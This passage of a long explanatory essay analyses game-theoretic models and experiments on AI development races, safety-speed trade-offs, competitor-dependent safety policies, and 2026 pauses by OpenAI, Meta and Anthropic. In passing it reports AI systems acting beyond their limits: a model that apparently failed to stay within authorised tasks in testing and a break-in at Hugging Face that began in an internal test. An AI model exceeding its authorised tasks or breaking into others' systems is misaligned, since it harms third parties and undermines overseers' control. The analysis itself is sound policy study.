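The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race or only endanger a win they would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if a rival is close behind. The difference grows when capability matters more. With µ at 5, two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 5% if teams know only their own capability and 19% if they know each other's. The order can reverse when both µ and enmity are low.

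In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to rival states and adds luck. Its measure of how reliably better performance wins is called decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and over 99% at 50. Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because when decisiveness is low, a state has little reason to risk disaster for a slightly better chance of winning.

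Luck also changes the effect of information. If the race is not very decisive, public knowledge of capabilities makes it safer than secrecy does, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. The danger from states that discover they are close outweighs this benefit only in highly decisive races. In one example with high enmity, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because teams knew their resources but not which approach would work. Today developers can compare new models on public tests, and they know that more compute usually produces a better one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most new language models are. Competition in AI may therefore have moved towards the most dangerous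 case, although developers still keep some models private for months.

The benefit of a long lead is also less certain between states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy risky technology. In the model, a moderately hostile laggard deploys the technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A government that makes its rival both weaker and more hostile might therefore not make anyone safer.

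### More companies in the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts some from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. In Loury's model of patent races, extra competitors also brought the invention forward, but the only harm he counted was their wasted effort.

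They also found that companies may race for something that none of them should want. Suppose a safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, while a catastrophe is worth −1 to both. One of two companies is already racing, with a 70% risk of catastrophe. Building AGI at that risk is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 even to a company certain to win, so both would prefer that nobody built it. But if the second company stays out, it still faces the 70% risk and expects −0.7. If it joins, has an even chance of winning and doesn't change the risk, it expects 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.55. Joining is better unless it raises the risk above 80%.

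In their model, this happens once the number of companies passes a threshold. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep building. They may want a rule that also binds their competitors.

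The critical size also matters for chip policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few companies and raises it when there are many. A chip shortage could therefore slow Chinese developers and make them less careful if there are few companies, or more careful if there are many.

The number of companies also matters for judging the US-China rivalry. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is 61% with four teams and 53% with three. If three of the four teams are American and one is Chinese, removing the Chinese team eliminates only a small part of the risk. The reduction would be even smaller if the Chinese team was already known to be well behind, but larger if the American teams feared a Chinese win much more than a win by another American team.

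### When regulation would help

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) looked for the conditions in which regulation improves the outcome. In their model, two developers race through many steps towards a prize. A careful developer pays for precautions and works at normal speed. A careless one skips them and works v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than calculate their best strategy. Some begin carefully and then do whatever their rival did in the previous step.

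First suppose that the prize is near and much larger than anything developers earn along the way. Two careful developers each get half of it. Two careless ones also split it, but they finish v times as soon and keep it with probability 1 − p. Per unit of time, each therefore earns v(1 − p) times as much as a careful developer would. They do better if everyone is careful whenever v(1 − p) is below 1, or

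p > 1 − 1/v.

But when a careful developer meets a careless one, the careless one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. A careful developer gets half a prize from one meeting and nothing from the other. A careless one gets a whole prize from one and half from the other, again multiplied by v(1 − p). Care therefore spreads only if 3v(1 − p) is below 1, or

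p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers are careful without being told to be. Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more if they were all careful, but they end up careless, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they all earn more if they all move fast, and Han and colleagues conclude that forcing them to be careful would only delay useful innovation.

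If the prize is far away, the income from each step matters more than winning. Developers can then be too cautious, and regulators may do better to encourage risk-taking. But when the prize is close and more than two developers compete for it, regulation helps over a wider range of risks, because one careless developer can beat all the careful ones.

This gives techno-optimists a reasonable argument against applying the same strict rules to every AI product. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by what the developers earn, and even when they let a setback spread, it spreads only to other developers. A 30% chance of disaster can therefore count as acceptable innovation, however many members of the public the disaster would hurt. Counting harm to the public would lower the 33% limit and leave fewer cases in which regulation only slows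 development.

Real companies also differ in influence. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues extended the model to networks in which a few developers have many more connections than the rest (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020). Carelessness was much less common in these networks, so there was less need for regulation. The researchers suggest regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few companies.

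### Does safety always cost speed?

Most of these models assume that a developer gives up speed or money whenever it takes more care. That is true of some precautions, such as long tests before release, but safety work can also make a product easier to sell. A business won't want a coding agent that sometimes deletes its files, and a model that reliably follows instructions is safer and more useful.

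Accidents also cost money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies whose accidents increase with the number of tokens they process, and counts those accidents as a production cost, so a company that prevents them saves money on everything it sells. In the model by Han and colleagues, customers may discover that a developer has been careless and refuse to use its product. The risk of losing customers matters a lot when the prize is distant and the developer depends on steady sales, but much less when an enormous prize is close.

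Changing Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much these effects matter. If each precaution slows a team half as much, the leader can take twice as many before the runner-up challenges it. With two teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 23%, exactly as if enmity had been halved. If each precaution slows a team a quarter as much as in the original model, the risk is 12%.

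Now suppose customers reward some precautions enough to offset the speed a team loses by taking them. If this is true of the first half of all possible precautions, a runner-up gains nothing by going below a safety level of 0.5. The leader can then choose 0.5 + D instead of D, and the risk falls from 42% to about 11%. If it were true of every precaution, all the teams would choose complete safety and the risk would be zero, however much they disliked each other. Competition would then make AI safer, as optimists hope.

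However, customers mostly reward the safety they can see. No customer could have inspected the internal OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Most victims of a biological weapon designed with AI would not be customers of the company that built the AI. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to improve everyday reliability more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is the sceptics' main concern.

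### If there is no single winner

The risk also falls if the runner-up can still do well. DeepSeek's R1 succeeded even though OpenAI's o1 came first, so enmity may be much lower between companies that sell AI services than between governments that expect one country to dominate the other permanently.

Developers could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise by every company to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half. Suppose also that, on a scale where disaster is worth 0 and keeping all the profit is worth 1, every company would value having it all given away at 0.6. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625. With two teams and µ at 2, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 28%. But each company must trust the winner to keep its promise, and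 that trust would be even harder to build between American and Chinese companies.

First movers don't always have an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make companies release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. It can also make them wait too long, because each would like to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk itself. A developer that can follow a rival's release quickly may have no reason to hurry.

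The contest for the prize is only part of the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates it from the hazard externality, the danger that a company creates for others and therefore ignores. The paper compares three racing companies with three that follow a common limit on research. In its illustrative calculations, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing when full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when that chance is 25%. The externality accounts for the rest. If every company published all its findings immediately, both problems would disappear, because no company could get ahead and each would face all the danger created by its own research. In reality, companies publish late or keep findings secret, so they can still race to get ahead.

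All these results come from calculations of developers' incentives, and laboratory experiments are needed to test whether people behave that way. Models in which rivals adjust over time, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also allow for more restraint.

### Who suffers from a disaster

Bova and colleagues point out that Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a disaster hurts every company equally. This makes losing less attractive, because the loser also suffers if the winner causes a disaster. If a disaster instead hurts only the company that causes it, a runner-up that stays careful gets 1 − e even when the leader causes one, so it challenges only when s − D is greater than 1 − e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 1 − e + D without being challenged. With two companies, µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 23% to about 11%.

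If the public bears most of the harm, however, companies have more reason to cut safety. Suppose a company thinks a rival's win is worth half as much as its own, but an accident would cost it only half the value of winning because it would survive and keep most of its business. Losing is then as bad for the company as causing an accident, so its enmity is effectively 1 instead of 0.5, and the risk of an accident rises from 23% to 42%. Smaller disasters can therefore be more likely than ones that would destroy the developer.

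Liability rules could make developers bear more of the cost of such accidents. They would work less well for a global catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and courts might no longer exist to order payment.

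## When rivals would restrain themselves: models with repeated choices

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what the others choose. Real developers make this choice repeatedly and can watch what their rivals do. A company might therefore slow down if it expected its rival to follow, and might keep an agreement to slow down if it knew that breaking it would restart the race.

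### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, roughly the level of capability that people know how to handle safely, rises at a steady rate g. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing company's capability. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If that company goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits, and the danger generally grows the further above the threshold the company is.

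A company's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's technology advances. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

In the simplest case, the hazard (the yearly rate at which disaster strikes) has the same value λ anywhere above the threshold. The companies start level with the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. If both pace, they move along the threshold at speed g, and their profits grow at only g(α − β) but in safety. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two courses are worth:

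racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more to both companies when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and g is 0.5. Pacing gives up half of that growth, or 10 percentage points a year, so it is better when the hazard is above 10% a year. With a discount rate of 25% and a hazard of 15%, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit, while racing is worth 5.

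Whether pacing can last depends on the same 10% limit. Below the limit, either company can do better by breaking away. A company that does so faces the same danger as in a joint race, because the danger depends only on the leader's technology, and it earns at least as much however its rival responds. Above the limit, pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by departing from it alone. Each can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever afterwards.

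However, racing can remain an equilibrium too. Imagine a company slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. The company can avoid danger for a while by slowing to the safe pace until the rival catches up. Its rival's progress hurts its profits either way, so the price of slowing down is all the growth it would have got from its own extra progress, (1 − g)α. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above this second limit. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the limits are 10% and 25%:

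| Hazard per year | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 10% to 25% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 25% | Pacing, but not racing regardless of danger |

In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing but may race because each expects the other to. This range is (1 − g)β wide, so expectations matter more when each company loses more from its rival's progress. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because pacing then slows growth less. If g rose to 0.8, the limits would fall to 4% and 10%.

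Restraint is harder if it starts late. Companies already above the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and during the pause their profits don't grow while their existing models remain dangerous. In the example, with a hazard of 15%, two evenly matched companies would pause if safety could catch up within about 15 months, and would otherwise keep racing.

### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see exactly how advanced the other is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a delay between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A company can race in secret and gain a lasting lead by the time its rival notices and responds. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, so cheating becomes more tempting.

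In the worked example, a hazard of 11% a year supports pacing only if the delay is no more than about five months. At 15%, the companies can tolerate a delay of about 28 months, because a company that cheats is also in more danger. A company could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, follow its internal research.

The model assumes that a new system does no harm until its developer deploys it. But OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test, so a secret race could cause damage before a rival could respond.

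In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about capabilities mostly makes the race riskier, but each competitor chooses only once. When rivals can respond to each other's choices, they can also use that information to match each other's restraint.

Even companies that want to stop may fail to do so together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use a model to explain why companies may fail to stop together. In the model, a company that stops can't start again, and danger comes from developing new technology rather than using it.

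If the companies can immediately see each other stop, the race ends before the danger becomes too great. A company that stops at the right moment knows that its rival will notice and would then gain too little from continuing alone to justify the risk. If the companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can destroy the agreement to stop immediately, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection restores the agreement.

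### Three reasons to race

Gan's model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. If they race, they devote half, reach the end of the period in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe.

These are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half.

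A company that delays by a month loses 0.25% of the value of its future profits because later profits are worth less to it, and another 2.5% because it becomes less likely to win commercial leadership. It therefore slows down alone only if the delay cuts the danger it faces by at least 2.75 percentage points (measured as hazard added up over the whole period).

A company that delays alone reduces the danger by only a third as much as all three companies would by delaying together, and its rivals benefit from that reduction as much as it does. This is the hazard externality. A company would choose a month's delay by itself only if the same delay by all three would remove at least 8.25 points of danger. Under a common rule, 0.25 points is enough, because no company loses ground in the contest and each gets the full benefit.

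| | Danger that a month's delay by all must remove | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

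Neither the contest nor the externality alone produces a very fast race, because the externality triples the effect of the contest. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces that risk to about 4%. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed, so these results aren't evidence of how strong the real contest is.

The 69-month figure also depends on the strong assumption that compute doubles every six months, which multiplies it almost 3,000 times over that period. Capability research gets only 0.06% of compute, so with a fixed supply the takeoff would take more than 70 years. A milder common rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most a year would cut the risk from 75% to 47%.

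One company's restraint helps much less than a rule for everyone. If one company alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from the common rule. Under the model's formula, the careful company would have only about a 1% chance of winning the contest.

Complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If companies published every capability finding immediately, that would remove both the contest and the hazard externality, so they would slow down just as much without anyone forcing them.

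Open weights fall well short of this, because a developer can release them without revealing its methods. The model leaves out foreign companies, which could use the published findings and keep their own private.

### Racing whatever the cost

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In this model, two states racing to deploy AGI ignore how bad a catastrophe would be.

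The first state to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI works and brings a prize V, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I.

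Suppose the AGI has a 50% chance of working, the prize is 60, the cost is 10 and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and letting the rival deploy is worth −50. If each state loses 1,000 instead, the payoffs become −480 and −500, and going first is still better by 20. States deploy despite expecting a loss over a range of prizes that Tan calls the "suicide region". With a catastrophe loss of 100, the region runs from 20 to 120, and a worse catastrophe makes it wider.

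The crucial assumption is that if one state waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk of catastrophe. If both waited, there would be no catastrophe or other loss, and each would get zero. Since zero is better than −30, two states that trusted each other to wait would both do so. The example therefore also has a peaceful equilibrium, much like the middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

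Tan defends the assumption by saying the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In their model, states choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, and cooperation can last when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, slowing down can work even during a race, because a leader that slows reduces the danger directly and its rival can respond.

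Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons makes the assumption clearer. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival is also deterred. Waiting is then worth about zero instead of −50, and a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

The size of the catastrophe also matters if one state thinks it is more careful than the other. A state that gives its own AGI a 60% chance of working and its rival's a 40% chance thinks going first would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, so it has more reason to hurry if the catastrophe would be worse. By the same formula, a state that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have a reason to hold back.

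The models differ on what would follow an accident that frightened everyone but did limited damage. Tan expects little to change unless governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers put up a large deposit before deployment or share the prize. In Tan's numerical example, the runner-up would have to get about 45% of the prize before the two states would wait until deployment was worth the risk for the two combined. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the accident alone could make pacing possible if it raised both companies' estimates of the hazard from 5% to 15% a year.

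### Waiting to learn

A state may also wait because it expects to understand the technology better later. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology or keep studying it. A state that deploys can choose a powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so a state that is behind may catch up while it waits.

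Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare states to runners near the finish to explain why a laggard can be more dangerous than an equal when hostility is high. Runners who are level have a good chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner, and the leader may take more risks in response. Hostility matters because a friendly laggard can accept losing. The researchers suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take such risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

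China could be a laggard of this kind if its leaders feared an American victory enough. But the model doesn't include fast-following, which is an easier way for Chinese developers to catch up than skipping safety work.

Safety research can also increase total risk. If a state has avoided the most powerful version of a technology because it is too dangerous, a small safety improvement may lead the state to deploy that version. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this is more likely when hostility is low, because a very hostile state may already be using the dangerous version.

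Gan finds a weaker effect of the same kind. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Gan also expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

### From companies to states

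Fudenberg and Koh say their model may also apply to competition between the United States and China. In one respect, restraint should be easier for states. The modeled companies care only about their own lost profits, while a government that also counted its citizens' lives would choose pacing at lower levels of danger.

But states that want power over each other may gain much less from joint progress than companies do. If two armies improve equally, neither gains an advantage. In the model, β is then almost as large as α, which brings the first limit in the worked example close to zero. Pacing is therefore better for both sides at almost any level of danger, because racing brings risk and hardly any gain. But the second limit stays at 25%, so racing also remains an equilibrium over a wide range. Distrust could keep two states racing even when both gain almost nothing from it.

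The United States also starts with a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing between unequal rivals requires the leader to slow down until the follower has caught up, which is what American opponents of slowing down fear. But the follower in the paper advances at full speed without any help from the leader. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers learn from American models, they would catch up more slowly than the paper assumes. Meanwhile, the United States could reduce the danger by slowing down alone, since the danger comes from the most advanced systems.

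Enforcement is the largest difference. The American government can set one limit for all American companies and send inspectors to check compliance, but it cannot do either in China. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a state's borders. Gan's figures of 69 months and 6% risk depend on a rule that binds every company at the frontier. If the rule did not cover capable Chinese developers, American companies would be like the one careful company whose rivals slow down only a little.

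A deal might still hold without an outside enforcer if each side kept gaining from it. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Both sides can sometimes have enough to gain to keep to such a pact voluntarily. In AI, the pact would require the United States to share knowledge with China while American companies are trying to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

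## What experiments and developers' conduct show

The models in the last two sections depend on assumptions about how developers respond to their rivals. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions by putting people, and later language models, in a simplified AI race. The conduct of real companies is more relevant but harder to interpret, because competitors, investors and the companies' own accidents often put conflicting pressures on them.

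### People in a simplified race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, almost half of them from South Africa.

In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe one, which advanced them 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points in that round. A player who moved unsafely against a safe rival earned 2.4 points to the rival's 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 each, and two safe players earned 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

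Moving unsafely was risky only for the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, a winner who made half their moves unsafely had a 30% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time, and their willingness to gamble made no detectable difference. Players in a group with a maximum risk of 10% chose it 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group only after seeing the earlier results.

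The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins outright and gets about 110 points. Even in the 90% group, that player has only a 10% chance of losing those points, so the expected score is still about 99. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a competitor can win by being only slightly less careful than its rival.

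After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so. In the most detailed analysis, this effect had a coefficient of 0.61. For someone who had just played safe and would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time, that raises the chance to about 65%. The p-value was 0.002, meaning that if there were no real effect, a pattern at least this strong would appear in only about two of every thousand experiments. The statistical model they had registered in advance found a weaker effect, with a coefficient of 0.28, which would raise the chance to only 57%. Its p-value was 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

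The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, a player one step behind would choose the unsafe move about 57% of the time instead of 50% (p = 0.048). In another, which ignores players' first moves, the effect is smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Both results apply only when both players had just played safe. Among players who had just moved unsafely, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do it again, perhaps because habitual risk-takers tend to get ahead. Catching up is also hard to distinguish from copying, because a rival's unsafe move leaves a safe player half a step behind.

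The experiment modestly supports models in which developers respond to each other's choices. Players also tended to switch to safe moves after a rival played safe, so restraint may spread the same way carelessness does.

But the experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because everyone in it had a rival and played for the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han cite some evidence from earlier experiments with other kinds of contest, in which people often took more risks when the winner got a larger share or when they had little chance of winning, though the results varied with the rules. The experiment also leaves out the harm to outsiders that worries sceptics most, because setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them. People playing for £2 may also behave very differently from a company's board.

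### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

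A rival's previous move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while people were only slightly more careful at high risk.

When the prompt described the company's executive as risk-loving instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

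It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs.

We can infer little from these results about the companies that built the models. Google's models took more risks than Anthropic's in this game, but that isn't evidence that Google tests its products less carefully. Adding competitors also had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so this is not a clean test of the theory that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

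### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The best documentary evidence for the sceptics is a change in Anthropic's safety policy. In 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced this with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do once it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress:

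| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor near this level has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it can |
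| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards, even though a close race is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, which leaves it free to decide either way.

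Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is very close to what the sceptics' models predict. However, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore loosened its promise because of pressure it expected, and the new wording is not evidence that it had already cut its precautions.

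GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, which has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk, so the old policy may have been less valuable than it appeared.

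In the policy, Anthropic doesn't name the competitors it is worried about, but other American companies would probably end its lead first. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Without Chinese competitors, Anthropic would still have had most of the reasons it gave for changing its policy.

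OpenAI added a similar clause to its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

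A reasonable argument for such a clause is that refusing to give criminals dangerous help prevents less harm if they can already get it from an unguarded model. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met. And if every developer had a similar clause, one careless release could lead the others to lower their standards one after another, even if each stayed a little more careful than the company it was reacting to.

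OpenAI published the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1 and may have had R1 in mind. But the wording applies to any leading developer, including American ones such as xAI and Meta. The clause is also only a permission, so it is weaker evidence than a case in which OpenAI removed a safeguard because of a rival.

The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly made its safety reviews much shorter since the release of GPT-4. Competition is a plausible cause, since companies were releasing models more often. But some of the time saved may have come from automated tests, which OpenAI was introducing alongside its in-depth reviews, so the shorter reviews were not necessarily worse. The period also began in 2023, well before DeepSeek became a serious competitor, so pressure from China can explain at most part of the change.

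### The pauses of 2026

If competition always overrode safety, no leading developer would have held back in 2026. Several did.

In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. The same month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

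Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg disclosed the delay in September, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down. The delay is a useful example because he was not campaigning for a general slowdown.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the sceptical reading, in which nobody can stop. They are weaker evidence that companies will accept a loss for the public's sake, because safety and commercial interest at least partly coincided in these cases. OpenAI's pause followed a series of security incidents, and more incidents could have driven away customers or brought stricter regulation. Businesses also have little use for a model that goes beyond its instructions. Sceptics can add that OpenAI stopped only after the incidents, which more careful work earlier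 might have prevented.

OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the company had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. This is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

OpenAI has tried to make progress easier to compare by publishing its models' scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. But outsiders can't check the scores because they come from OpenAI's internal code. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning.

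Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the optimists. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. He said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had caused the delay.

The six-week delay equaled about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers. It was therefore a much bigger risk in Anthropic's competition with OpenAI and Google than in its competition with China.

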